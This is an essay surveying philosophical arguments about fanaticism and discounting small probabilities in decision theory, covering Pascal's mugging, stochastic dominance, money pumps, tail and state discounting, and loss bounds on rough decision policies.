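In his 2026 book on small probabilities, Tarsney considers an argument of this type the most compelling one for fanaticism, but he does not accept it. He thinks it can be reasonable to care about how individual fates are connected. The all-or-nothing plan almost certainly leaves everyone to die, so someone who wants above all to avoid that outcome has a reason to pick a group, even though this improves no individual's chances. He also proves that, for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, the principle that only individual prospects matter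 can conflict with an even more basic one. It can imply that two gambles are equally good even though every outcome of one is better than every outcome of the other.

### What fanatics would have to give up

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) describes a choice between a sure good and a gamble with one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of success. The sure good is hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness for all sentient life on Earth. The gamble brings an even better future if it succeeds and immediate annihilation if it fails. A fanatic must hold that some future would be good enough to make the gamble the better choice. Most people find this very hard to accept.

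Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are a poor guide. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings show that people tend to treat small probabilities as zero when they clearly shouldn't, which is some reason to distrust the intuition that a chance of one in a googol cannot matter. They don't show that this intuition is wrong.

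Fanaticism becomes more disturbing when infinite goods are possible. If a tiny chance of a large finite good is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite good must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are very confident, but not certain, that nobody can ever create infinite value. They could use their resources to build a finite utopia or to search for a way to create infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably put nearly everything into the search. Each failure will make them more pessimistic, but they will continue as long as any chance remains.

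### Pascal's mugging

A stranger could take advantage of fanatics without offering them any evidence. Suppose a stranger promises Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for his wallet, which he values as much as one happy day. If Pascal's credence in the promise is 10⁻¹⁶, it is worth a hundred days on average, so he should hand over the wallet if he maximizes expected days. If his credence were 10⁻³⁰, the stranger could promise 10³² days instead. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and Nick Bostrom used it in 2009 to argue against maximizing expected value.

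Pascal might answer that larger promises are less believable, because a liar can name any number while an honest stranger can promise only what he can deliver. This answer works only if Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows. If his credence in a promise of N days is 0.1 ÷ N, every promise has an expected value of a tenth of a day, and he can keep his wallet. If it is 0.1 ÷ √N, any promise of more than a hundred days has an expected value of more than one day and is worth accepting.

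Such a steep fall is difficult to justify for every possible promise. The stranger can write "10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ days" on a slip of paper. To refuse, Pascal would need a credence below one in that number, which is so low that no evidence he could gather in his lifetime would raise it appreciably. Even if this reply works against strangers, it doesn't answer the continuum argument, because the devil's tickets have stated probabilities and fanaticism is a claim about what to do once the probabilities are settled.

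Bounded utility deals with the mugger more directly. With the formula above, one happy day has a utility of about 0.000027, and no promise can have a utility above 1. Pascal should therefore refuse whenever his credence in the promise is below about one in 36,500, whatever number the stranger names. This reply works, but anyone who uses it must accept the drawbacks of timidity.

It may also be hard to keep utility bounded when one is unsure about ethics. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory with an upper limit on value and 1% in a theory on which every additional good life adds the same amount. If this person treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, their combined utility is a weighted sum of the two theories' utilities, which has no upper limit because the second theory has none. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that even a slight credence in a reckless theory would make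 such a person reckless. They add that this could be a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently, for example by following the theory that seems most probable.

Another reply is that people who maximize expected value don't have to pay the mugger. Other uses of the money may offer a better chance of an enormous benefit. Wilkinson describes a donor who could give $2,000 to research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. A fanatic who knows of such research has no reason to give the money to a mugger. Some unknown power might also reward people who refuse muggers. If Pascal thought this exactly as probable as the mugger being honest, and the rewards were equal, the two possibilities would cancel out.

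These considerations may justify refusing to pay, but for the wrong reason, since the donor has only exchanged one long shot for another. The cancellation also has to be almost perfect. If paying is more likely than refusing to bring 10¹⁸ happy days, even by only 10⁻¹⁷, the difference is worth ten days and Pascal should pay. An expected value maximizer can consistently refuse the mugger, but whether to refuse will depend on comparing tiny probabilities, which nobody knows how to do.

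### Deciding without expected values

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) proposes replacing expected value with the weaker rule that a choice is rational as long as no available option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails stochastically dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both give an even chance of at least $1, but only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2.

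On its own, this rule permits almost any choice. For example, a gamble might save two people if a coin lands heads and kill one if it lands tails. The gamble has a higher chance of saving two people, but doing nothing has a higher chance of avoiding a death, so neither option dominates the other.

The result changes when the person cares about the total value in the world and is uncertain what that total is. If value is measured in lives, one target might be a total of at least 1,000. If the rest of the world contributes 998 or 999, the gamble reaches the target when the coin lands heads. If the rest contributes exactly 1,000, the gamble misses the target when the coin lands tails. The gamble therefore has an even chance of helping in two cases and an even chance of hurting in one. When the three cases are about equally probable, the gamble is more likely than doing nothing to reach the target.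 If the uncertainty is wide enough and the probability of extreme totals falls off slowly enough, the same is true of every target, so the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing.

The uncertainty doesn't have to be very large. Tarsney considers someone who is 95% sure that the total is within 500 lives of their estimate. He keeps the 50% chance of killing one person but varies the chance of saving two. Expected value favors the gamble if that chance is above 25%, and stochastic dominance requires it if the chance is above about 25.2%.

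For very small probabilities, however, the two rules can disagree. A sure benefit of one life reaches a target whenever the rest of the world falls just short of it. A long shot raises the chance of reaching any target by at most its own probability of success. If that probability is smaller than the chance of falling just short, the long shot cannot dominate the sure benefit, however large its prize. For an enormous prize, Tarsney's later book gives a threshold probability of roughly the sure benefit divided by the width of the range that contains the middle half of one's uncertainty.

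To apply this formula to the laboratory director from earlier, suppose the isotope is certain to save a hundred lives and the middle half of the director's uncertainty about the rest of the world spans a trillion lives. The threshold is then roughly one in ten billion. The machine's one-in-a-billion danger is above that, so if a hundred trillion future lives are at stake, stochastic dominance requires the director to leave the machine off. If the danger were one in a trillion, the expected benefit and expected loss would be equal, and stochastic dominance would permit either choice.

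Pascal may well be free to refuse if his credence that the stranger will keep the promise is 10⁻³⁰. But suppose his credence is 10⁻¹⁶, he cares about happiness everywhere, and his uncertainty about the total spans more than about 400 billion human lifetimes. The formula then implies that he should pay for the promise of 10¹⁸ days. Stochastic dominance allows people to refuse sufficiently improbable promises, but the probability below which they may refuse can be far lower than most people would like.

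This proposal also makes remote events relevant, which is what Wilkinson finds absurd. Someone who simply maximizes expected value can ignore the value of the ancient world, because it is the same whichever option they choose. On Tarsney's view, uncertainty about that value can turn an optional gamble into a required one. He accepts this consequence because the principle behind it is so hard to deny. If one option is at least as likely as another to reach any level of value, and more likely to reach some, it is hard to see a reason to prefer the other.

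### Limits on both sides

Tarsney's 2026 book rejects both fanaticism and its most general denial. His case against fanaticism uses a game like the St. Petersburg game. Because each prize is finite, a fanatic will always prefer a new game to the prize she has won. Suppose she is offered a ticket that adds a day to whatever the game pays and lets her exchange her prize, once she knows it, for a new game without the bonus. She can foresee that she will make the exchange whatever she wins, and so lose the bonus. By her own standards, she therefore does better to choose a ticket that adds only half a day and allows no exchange. But if she took the first ticket and kept her prize, she would get half a day more in every case.

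A fanatic can reply that such traps are a misfortune, not a sign of irrationality, and that they depend on games with no maximum length, which nobody will ever play. Tarsney admits that the first reply has some force but counts the traps heavily against fanaticism.

Tarsney's argument against the opposite view does not rely on infinite games. In real life, people rarely choose between a certainty and a tiny chance. For example, a voter's favourite candidate might already have a 50% chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Someone who dislikes fanaticism will probably say that a large enough sure benefit is better than such a small shift in probability, whatever the stakes. Tarsney shows that this view leads to circular preferences.

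Suppose a rescue plan will save 1,000 people, and someone will draw a number from 1 to 100 before it begins. A woman always prefers saving one more life for certain to any change in what happens with a probability of 1%. She therefore approves a change that adds one life saved whatever number is drawn, but subtracts a hundred if the number is 1. She then approves the same change for 2, and so on up to 100. After these hundred changes, the gains and losses cancel for every number, so the plan saves 1,000 people again, even though she considered every change an improvement. With a threshold of one in a billion, returning to the original plan would take a billion changes, so her preferences would be harder to exploit but still incoherent.

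People with bounded utility avoid the circle, as long as there is always a better outcome and they prefer it. But to do so, they must sometimes choose a tiny shift in probability over a large sure benefit. If the world is already likely to turn out extremely well, saving another thousand lives may add less to their expected utility than a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Bounded utility therefore protects less against long shots than the case of Pascal's wallet suggests.

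Tarsney concludes that rational people can differ in how they weigh sure benefits against long shots. They can set an upper limit on utility, at any level, or leave some of these comparisons unsettled. But they cannot rationally be fanatical without limit, or hold that a sure benefit always outweighs a small enough shift in probability.

In practice, he thinks, this leaves less freedom than it seems to. People who care about the total value of the world are so uncertain about it that stochastic dominance will often require them to choose the option with the higher expected value, even when its chance of success is very small. The requirement no longer applies when the chance is small enough compared with the sacrifice involved. For example, a person might at any moment be carrying, without symptoms, a new disease that could end humanity. If the future is valuable enough, maximizing expected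 value could require that person to wear full protective equipment to work every day, but stochastic dominance probably would not.

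## Whether a rule for ignoring small probabilities can be consistent

Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a rule that works for every choice, not only for Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg game. Critics argue that every rule proposed so far either leaves out things that plainly matter or leads the person who follows it into contradictions.

### A game in which every result is improbable

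Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random, from −1 up to some very large number, and pays the player that many dollars. Suppose the largest number is 9,999,998, which makes ten million possible results. The only possible loss is one dollar, and the average payment is about five million dollars. Yet each result has a probability of one in ten million, so a person who ignores every outcome less probable than one in a million would ignore all of them.

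She could lower her threshold until some outcome counts, but that does not always work. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a case from Beckstead and Thomas in which the payment can be any real number between zero and one. Every exact amount has a probability of zero, so no threshold above zero is low enough.

She could also use a relative threshold, one of the refinements Tarsney considers. Suppose she ignores any outcome that is at least a thousand times less probable than the most probable one. A ticket with an even chance of a million dollars is then worth half a million to her. Now suppose the organisers add a random bonus of 1 to 1,000 cents to the prize. The ticket is now slightly better, but each of the thousand possible prizes is a thousand times less probable than winning nothing, so she ignores them all and considers the ticket worthless.

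Tail discounting avoids this problem because it does not require a list of separate outcomes. In Pruss's game, a tail discounter with a threshold of one in a million removes the ten highest and the ten lowest payments and averages the rest, which still gives about five million dollars. If someone splits one outcome into a thousand slightly different ones, the new outcomes together keep the same place in the ranking and the same total probability, so the value hardly changes. Pruss recommends a close variant that counts each extreme payment as equal to the nearest payment he keeps, instead of removing it. Tarsney rejects tail discounting for other reasons, but he agrees that its results do not depend on how finely people describe the outcomes.

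### Fanatical choices or circular preferences

Anyone who ignores small probabilities has to separate those that are safe to ignore from those that matter when taken together, as in Pruss's game. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every precise way of doing this leads either to fanatical choices, as bad as those of people who maximize expected value, or to preferences that run in a circle.

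Tail discounting leads to fanatical choices. Suppose that a hundred trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives this century, and that the chance of survival is 50%. A government can either save 1,000 people for certain or raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, which is worth 10,000 lives on average. If it uses tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million, it ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the millionth of the probability at each end. The change in the chance of survival falls in the middle of the ranking, so the government counts it in full and lets the 1,000 people die.

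If survival were otherwise impossible, the same improvement would fall entirely within the best millionth, so a tail discounter would ignore it and save the 1,000 people. But practical choices are rarely like this, as Tarsney's voter example showed, so she will count most of the long shots she hoped to ignore.

To ignore the tiny change itself, she has to compare her options situation by situation and leave out those that are too improbable. Kosonen calls this state discounting and shows how it can make preferences circular. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and three options pay as follows.

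| Number drawn | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

The discounter ignores any situation with a probability below 2%. When she compares A with B, she treats 1 and 2 as a single situation, since each option pays the same on both numbers. That situation has a probability of 2%, so she counts it and prefers A, which is worth $20, to B, which is worth $10. When she compares B with C, the number 1 is a situation of its own with a probability of 1%, so she ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. When she compares C with A, 1 and 2 are separate situations. She ignores both and prefers C, which then pays $1, to A, which pays nothing. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

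Lowering the threshold does not remove the three-step circle. With a threshold of one in a million, it appears again if there are two million numbers and the large prize is more than ten million dollars.

The discounter can break the circle by comparing all three options at once. She then treats the numbers 1 and 2 as separate situations, so she ignores both and chooses B. But if C is no longer available, she switches from B to A, even though she would not have chosen C.

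Tarsney also describes a rule that would protect her from long shots in every case, which he calls quantile discounting. She ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the options position by position, for example median against median. She prefers the option that is better at nearly every position, however much worse it is at the rest. Under this rule she would save the 1,000 people whatever the chance of human survival. But she would also go in the same circle as the woman with the rescue plan in the previous section, who approved a hundred changes and ended up where she had started. According to Cibinel, letting the threshold vary with the context brings back either the fanatical choices or the circles.

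Tarsney's own solution is to leave some preferences unsettled. Suppose the rescue plan is slightly worse, so that each change saves one more person whatever number comes up but 101 fewer if one particular number does, with a different number for each change. After all hundred changes, the plan saves 999 people instead of the original 1,000. The woman starts with no view about any single change, but each time she accepts one, she commits herself to ranking the new plan at least as high as the one before. She can accept 99 changes, which leave her with a plan that saves 998 people on 99 of the numbers and 1,099 on the last one. She can't accept the hundredth, because she would then be committed to ranking a plan that saves 999 people at least as high as the original, which is clearly better.

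She has acted exactly like a discounter for 99 choices in a row. But she can claim only that she may ignore small probabilities until her earlier choices rule it out, not that reason requires people to ignore them.

### Paying for a gamble one already owns

Philosophers also test preferences by asking whether a trader could exploit them. A money pump is a series of trades that a person would find acceptable one at a time but that together are certain to leave them worse off. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the principles behind expected utility theory. Kosonen applies one of these money pumps to both stochastic and tail discounters.

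Suppose a woman holds a gamble that depends on a random number from 1 to 100. If the number is 3 or higher, she wins a dollar. If it is 1 or 2, she tosses a fair coin, winning a dollar on heads and losing a million dollars on tails. She is a stochastic discounter with a threshold of 2%, so she ignores the 1% overall chance of losing the million and values the gamble at 99 cents.

A trader tells her he will make up to two offers. Before the draw, he will offer to swap her gamble for one that pays half a cent less in every case. If she refuses and the number is 1 or 2, he will offer to cancel the coin toss, so that she neither wins nor loses anything.

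She foresees that she would accept the second offer if she reached it, because a 50% chance of losing a million dollars is far above her threshold. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with a 98% chance of a dollar and a 2% chance of nothing, which she values at 98 cents, while accepting it would leave her with a gamble she values at about 98.5 cents. So she accepts the first offer and pays half a cent for a gamble she could have kept for free by refusing both.

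The half cent hardly matters. What is disturbing is that she has paid to avoid a free chance to escape the coin toss.

The trick works because she breaks a principle called independence. If one gamble is better than another, a chance of the better gamble should be better than the same chance of the worse one, all else equal. She prefers getting nothing to taking the coin toss. But when both come with a 98% chance of a dollar, she prefers a 2% chance of the coin toss to a 2% chance of nothing.

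Monton's advice to judge similar choices together does not help her, because there is only one draw. She could instead reject the assumption that she should think ahead. If she did whatever seemed best at each moment, she would refuse the first offer, accept the second if it came, and pay nothing. But the trader could then start her with the safer gamble, which pays a dollar on 3 or higher and nothing otherwise. She would pay half a cent to exchange it for the riskier one and, if the number was 1 or 2, pay again to cancel the coin toss, so she would lose money whatever the number was.

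Kosonen shows that a short-sighted discounter can also end up with a gamble that she would reject if she considered it as a whole. Suppose her threshold is just below 1%. She accepts a gamble that has a 1% chance of winning her $10 and otherwise costs her a cent. If she wins, she exchanges the $10 for a gamble that has a 1% chance of winning her $10,000 and otherwise costs her $10. If she wins again, she exchanges the $10,000 for a gamble that has a 1% chance of winning her $10 million and otherwise costs her $10,000. Each chance is above her threshold, but together they give her a one-in-a-million chance of winning the $10 million and a near certainty of losing money.

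A better reply for the discounter is to reject the assumption that past plans are irrelevant to what she should do now. A resolute chooser makes a plan and follows it unless something unexpected happens. She would plan to refuse both of the trader's offers and pay him nothing. But if the number was 1 or 2, she would have to toss the coin, risking a million dollars to win one, when she could walk away. Kosonen thinks no reasonable person would do this. The example also works with a loss of any size, and with a coin that is almost certain to land tails.

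The resolute chooser can answer that a choice may be reasonable as part of a good plan even if it would be foolish on its own. But Kosonen points out that the difficulty remains even without a trader. If the woman could decide before the draw whether to toss the coin, she would commit to tossing it, refusing free information so that she could not act on it.

This difficulty affects the most sensible kind of discounter, such as the laboratory director from the first section, who ignored a one-in-a-billion danger but counted it once a measurement had raised its probability. The trader exploits this willingness to reconsider. A discounter can avoid the trap by sticking to the original plan, but must then treat a danger as negligible after learning that it is not.

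### A billion missiles

Small chances can also add up across many people. Suppose that an asteroid will kill everyone on Earth unless someone deflects it. A billion people each own a missile that has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the asteroid, independently of the others, and is moderately expensive to fire. The philosopher Richard Chappell has used a case like this against people who ignore probabilities below one in 100 million. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile hits is

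1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

But each owner sees that her own missile's chance of hitting is a tenth of the threshold, so she counts the cost of firing and ignores the benefit. All the owners reason this way, so nobody fires and everybody dies. An owner who counted every probability would find that her missile saves about eight lives on average if nobody else fires, and about three if everyone else does, because there is then a 37% chance that all the other missiles miss.

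If one person owned all the missiles, she could judge the launches together. Pruss suggests doing this by trimming the possible results of a whole policy instead of those of a single choice. If someone is offered the same small chance of a huge benefit often enough, a policy of always accepting has a substantial chance of success, so trimming does not remove that outcome.

The owner of a single missile, however, cannot adopt a policy for a billion people. Kosonen examines the idea that each person should consider the difference that the group can make together. But if the others are not going to fire, one missile still has only a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and it is hard to see why its owner should act on a 63% chance that depends on the others firing. The owner would also need to know which group to consider, because the billion owners together have a good chance of success, but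 the nine owners on her street have a combined chance below the threshold.

For tail discounters, the answer depends on how many others they expect to fire. A tail discounter ignores a one-in-100-million share of good outcomes, which is about the combined chance of ten missiles. Any further missile counts almost in full, so an owner has a reason to fire only if they expect at least ten others to fire. A billion tail discounters might therefore all fire, or none of them might.

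When tail discounters do fire, they do so because their rule counts tiny changes in the middle of the ranking, the feature Cibinel and Tarsney consider fanatical. A state discounter never fires, because she ignores the improbable situation in which her missile is the only one to hit. Discounters who are better protected against long shots are therefore more likely to fail together.

### Choosing between two long shots

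Suppose an owner has a free missile and can choose between two launchers, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The only difference is that one comes with a billion-dollar reward if the missile hits. If she treats success as impossible, she has no reason to prefer the launcher with the reward. Yet that launcher dominates the other, which in decision theory means that it cannot turn out worse and might turn out better.

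Monton's remedy is to add a separate rule for choosing an option that dominates the others. But suppose instead that the launchers offer the same reward and have different chances of success, one in a billion and one in two billion. Neither dominates the other situation by situation, because the less reliable launcher might hit when the other would miss. To choose well, the owner has to compare the two probabilities that she was going to ignore. She can do this by ranking options by their discounted value first, then using ordinary expected utility to break ties.

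This works only with some procedures. Kosonen takes the gamble that pays $10 with probability 50%, $100 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise, and improves it by replacing $10 with $100 in one case out of a hundred. With a threshold of 3%, naive discounting values the original gamble at $5.05 but the improved one at only $5.00, because ignoring the $100 prizes now leaves a smaller chance of $10. A naive discounter therefore prefers the worse gamble, and there is no tie to break. A tail discounter values both at $5.11, breaks the tie by comparing their ordinary expected values of $6.00 and $6.90, and correctly chooses the improved one.

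Monton also replies that people who maximize expected utility have trouble with dominance. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, a prize for hitting one exact point has an expected utility of zero, even though having a chance at the prize is better than having none. So even the standard theory needs a tie-breaking rule, but only for events of probability zero, whereas a discounter needs one for events with a small positive probability, such as a missile strike.

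Breaking ties in this way lets very improbable outcomes affect a few decisions. If Pascal were otherwise exactly indifferent between keeping his wallet and giving it away, the mugger's promise would lead him to give it away. Since exact ties are rare, this is a minor drawback compared with violating dominance.

### Where the threshold lies

A discounter also has to explain why the threshold is one in a million and not one in two million. Suppose she ignores probabilities below one in a million, and owns a ticket with exactly a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. The ticket is worth $1,000 to her. Now suppose the organisers will cancel the ticket if a fair coin lands heads forty times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a trillion. Her chance of winning is now just below the threshold, so the ticket is worth nothing to her. She would therefore pay hundreds of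 dollars to remove the cancellation condition, even though it would almost certainly never be met.

Kosonen describes a money pump of this kind but finds it less worrying than the one with the coin toss, because the discounter at least gets something in return for her money. It is still odd that someone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities would care so much about a tiny change in a probability.

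The discounter might say that the threshold is vague, or count probabilities just above it only in part. Tail discounting does the second, because it removes the same amount of probability from the end of every ranking of outcomes. With a threshold of one in a million, a two-in-a-million chance of a great prize counts for about half its full weight. A ticket's value then rises gradually from zero as the chance of winning passes the threshold, and a small flaw in the ticket lowers its value only slightly unless the prize is enormous.

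A rule that discounts small probabilities gradually still needs a somewhat arbitrary starting point. Stochastic dominance offers a less arbitrary guide for people who care about the total value of the world. Tarsney conservatively suggests that, when the stakes are astronomical, it requires them to count changes in probability well above one in a billion. Changes of around 10⁻³⁰ are far below that figure.

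In the epistemic version, the limits of the evidence give a reason for putting the threshold in a particular place. The principles of rational choice are the same above and below the threshold, but people lack the evidence to apply them below it.

The other objections, in the forms given here, don't apply to the epistemic version either, because they involve known odds. Someone who ignores probabilities only when the evidence is too coarse will play Pruss's game, cancel the coin toss and fire the missile. If she knows that one launcher is twice as reliable as another, she can use that fact even if she has no precise figure for either.

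Her preferences can still be circular. Suppose the laboratory director cannot tell a danger of 1 in a billion from one of 1.5 in a billion, or 1.5 from 2, but can tell 1 from 2. If she treats indistinguishable dangers as equal, she will accept a small bonus for moving from 1 to 1.5, and another for moving from 1.5 to 2. She might then give up both bonuses to go back from 2 to 1. To avoid this, she has to settle on definite estimates or keep track of her earlier choices.

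### What a discounter must give up

Expected utility theory follows from four principles: a person can compare any two options, her preferences are transitive, they satisfy independence, and they do not jump when probabilities change very slightly. Anyone who departs from the theory has to give up at least one of these.

Tail discounting with a tie-breaking rule is probably the best choice for someone who wants to ignore small probabilities even when they are known exactly. It still works when outcomes are described so finely that each is very improbable, it respects dominance, and it does not produce cyclic preferences. But a tail discounter must give up independence. She must then either be open to exploitation by a trader or stick to some plans even after the improbable event that made them dangerous has happened. Discounting also loses much of its appeal, because she still has to count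 tiny changes in the probabilities of outcomes that are already uncertain.

If she wants to ignore those changes too, she has to either accept circular preferences or follow Tarsney and leave many comparisons unsettled. Cibinel concludes that, without a general framework for discounting, people must either accept fanaticism or doubt that any theory can tell them how to decide. Tarsney's proposal is a reason to resist that conclusion, but it lets people ignore small probabilities only some of the time.

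## The case that a decision procedure need not be accurate in very improbable worlds

People who ignore small probabilities get into trouble because they change the rule for choosing. Those who take a third position keep the rule and count every probability at full weight, with no threshold. But they point out that a decision procedure can be excellent overall even if it would go badly wrong in some very improbable world. They leave the procedure as it is if correcting it would do more harm than its mistakes do.

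### How much a mistake can cost

Compare a careful policy, which does the best thing after every observation, with a rough one that leads to the same outcomes in nearly every world. Let d be the total prior probability of the worlds in which their outcomes differ, and let G be the gap in utility between the best and worst possible outcomes. Judged ex ante, the rough policy loses at most d × G:

expected utility of careful policy − expected utility of rough policy ≤ d × G.

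This is because the difference is a sum over worlds, where each world contributes its prior probability times the difference between the two policies' results there. Worlds where the results are the same contribute nothing. The other worlds have a total probability of d, and each contributes at most its probability times G, because a mistake can at worst turn the best outcome into the worst.

If d is one in a billion and G is $1 million, as with the machine whose failure wastes that much, the expected loss is at most $0.001. If the careful policy takes extra thought that costs $0.01, it costs at least $0.009 more than it saves. The careful policy can be worth its cost only when G exceeds $0.01 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or $10 million. That threshold assumes the rough policy makes the worst possible mistake. If the rough policy typically gives up only a tenth of G, the threshold rises to $100 million.

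Unlike a fixed threshold, the break-even point depends on the stakes. A director who counts eight billion lives as at stake could face an expected loss of eight lives, which is far worse than spending an afternoon checking a machine. The argument therefore justifies rough reasoning about a wasted million dollars but not about an equally improbable end of the world.

It also avoids the money pumps that trouble discounters. A woman who ranks policies by expected utility, counting the time and effort of thinking against them, still satisfies independence. A trader could exploit her mistakes only in the worlds where she makes them, so by her own prior his expected gain from them is at most d × G.

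### When to do the thinking

Keeping track of very small probabilities takes time that a person could spend on more likely events. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, describes anticipation as a kind of bet. Anticipating an event means thinking about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and a waste of time if it doesn't. A person who is surprised has lost such a bet by thinking about something else. Someone who made no plans for a one-in-a-billion failure may have bet well even if the failure occurs.

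But the effort that thinking takes depends on when one does it. The comparison of three policies below uses the numbers above and assumes that signs of the failure appear only when it has happened and leave enough time to think.

| Policy | Expected cost of thinking | Largest expected loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the right response in advance | 0.01 | 0 |
| Never work it out | 0 | 0.001 |
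| Work it out only if signs of the failure appear | 0.00000000001 | 0 |

The last policy is far better than the other two, even if false alarms make the person stop and think once in a million cases, which raises its expected loss to only 0.00000001. The bound therefore gives a good reason not to prepare for a remote possibility, but a much weaker reason to keep reasoning badly once there is evidence for that possibility. Waiting for evidence fails when the response needs long preparation or when the first sign comes too late, as with a machine that destroys the world on its first run.

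### Probability as a degree of caring

An idea about what probabilities are also supports the third position. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) compares four answers. Perhaps only one possible world is real, and probabilities express beliefs about which one it is. Perhaps all possible worlds are real, and probabilities express beliefs about which one a person is in. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, and a world's probability measures how real it is. Or perhaps all possible worlds are real, and a world's probability measures how much a person cares about it.

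Dai leans towards the last answer. On every reading, a person needs starting weights before observing anything, and he finds no way of choosing them that isn't arbitrary. This looks like a defect if the weights are beliefs, but people may be entitled to arbitrary values. Expected utility calculations stay the same, because they multiply each utility by the same weight whether it measures belief or concern.

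On this reading, a woman with a credence of one in a billion that a machine is faulty gives the worlds with a faulty machine a billionth of her total concern. She would be foolish to spend a cent's worth of effort in all the other worlds to prevent at most a tenth of a cent's worth of harm.

It does not follow that she may choose badly in a faulty world when choosing well is just as easy. If a red light comes on, her choice affects only the worlds where it does. She may care very little about all of those worlds together, but she still cares about some more than others, and her relative concern for them determines which act is best.

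A reader of Dai's essay objected that, if the weights are only a matter of caring, people might as well care only about worlds where everything turns out as they wish. The reply was that people do not in fact care in this way. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would be unlikely to put all his money into lottery tickets. This is probably true of most people, but it gives no reason to think that someone who did care in this way would be making a mistake. Matolcsi, who is sympathetic to the caring view, feels the same difficulty. Someone who gives a 50% probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room seems to be wrong in some way that someone who prefers vanilla ice cream is not.

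In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi divides his concern among many ways of weighting worlds and limits how much each can contribute. For example, one weighting might cover all of space and time and receive 2% of his concern. If he learned that space contains a hundred times as many stars as he thought, that weighting's share would stay at 2% rather than rise to 200%. This keeps the gap between the best and worst outcomes finite, which the loss bound requires.

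He rejects Scott Garrabrant's proposal to care about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their laws. He gives simplicity only about 0.1% of his concern, and thinks he could just as well rank worlds by how dramatic they are. He still acts almost as if only simple worlds mattered, because the world he observes looks simple and he has little idea how to help the others. He estimates that the other worlds account for about 1% of his influence on what he values, but admits that such numbers are more or less made up. Insofar as he cares about dramatic worlds, he mostly wants to choose well if he ever finds himself in one, which fits the policy of waiting for signs.

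### Where the bound stops helping

The inequality is simple arithmetic, so a person can go wrong with it only by putting in the wrong numbers or by applying it where the two policies differ in more worlds than she thinks.

The gap between the probability of error and the expected loss may have no limit. In a series of worlds modeled on the St. Petersburg game, the first world could have a probability of 1/2 and a possible loss of 2, with the probability halving and the loss doubling in each world after that. A woman who makes mistakes in every world after the thirtieth and no others has about a one in a billion chance of error, but her expected loss is infinite because each of those worlds adds 1 to it.

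Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that this can happen with a widely used type of prior, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. A stranger's promise to save a googol lives (about 2³³²) would therefore have little expected value if the full story behind it took more than 332 bits to describe. If he promised to save a googolplex lives instead (1 followed by a googol zeros), the number would take only a few more words to describe, but the story would need more than a googol bits to offset it. Stakes can grow so much faster than complexity that the expected utility of an ordinary act has no finite value.

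Limiting utility both above and below solves this problem. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the loss is at most d, whatever anyone promises. A person who relies on the bound must therefore accept some of the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas described, or show that the stakes in her own decision are limited.

Many small probabilities can also add up, as they do in Pruss's game. The loss bound accounts for this if d is the total probability of all the worlds in which the policy goes wrong.

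Suppose a machine can fail in ten million ways, each with a probability of one in a billion, and no two can happen together. Their total probability is 1%, so with a gap of a million, the expected loss could be as high as 10,000. If working out a response to one failure takes effort worth 0.01, doing so separately for all ten million would take 100,000, which is still more than the expected loss. But a single habit that deals with all of them, such as shutting the machine down whenever it does something unexpected, could be worth up to 10,000. We would overlook that value if we considered each failure on its own.

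The bound uses the person's own prior estimate of d, which may be wrong too. The doubts about models in the laboratory director's case also apply to this estimate. If there is one chance in ten thousand that the method behind the estimate is mistaken, and the failure would then have a probability of 1%, this possibility adds one in a million to d. The possible loss then rises from 0.001 to about 1, which is a hundred times the loss from thinking carefully.

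However, a person cannot protect herself by raising every tiny probability. In a fair lottery with a billion tickets and one winner, giving each ticket a one-in-a-million chance would make the probabilities add up to a thousand instead of one. Yudkowsky uses this point against a mugger who asks whether anyone could make an astronomical number of statements and be wrong only once. He admits that nobody could, but that is no reason to raise the probability of whatever the mugger says. A person needs a specific reason to distrust a particular estimate, such as an untested assumption in the engineers' model.

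Finally, behavior in an improbable world can change what happens in probable ones. Mowshowitz (2017), in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, observes that robbers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over money to someone with a gun. If people also handed over money to someone with a banana, robbers would use bananas. Suppose a cashier would give $10,000 to anyone who pointed a banana at her, and the chance of this happening in a given year is one in a billion. The bound seems to put the annual cost of her mistake at a thousandth of a cent. But if word gets out and a robber with a banana comes every week, she will lose $520,000 a year. The bound does not apply here because its derivation assumed that the two policies have the same results outside the improbable worlds.

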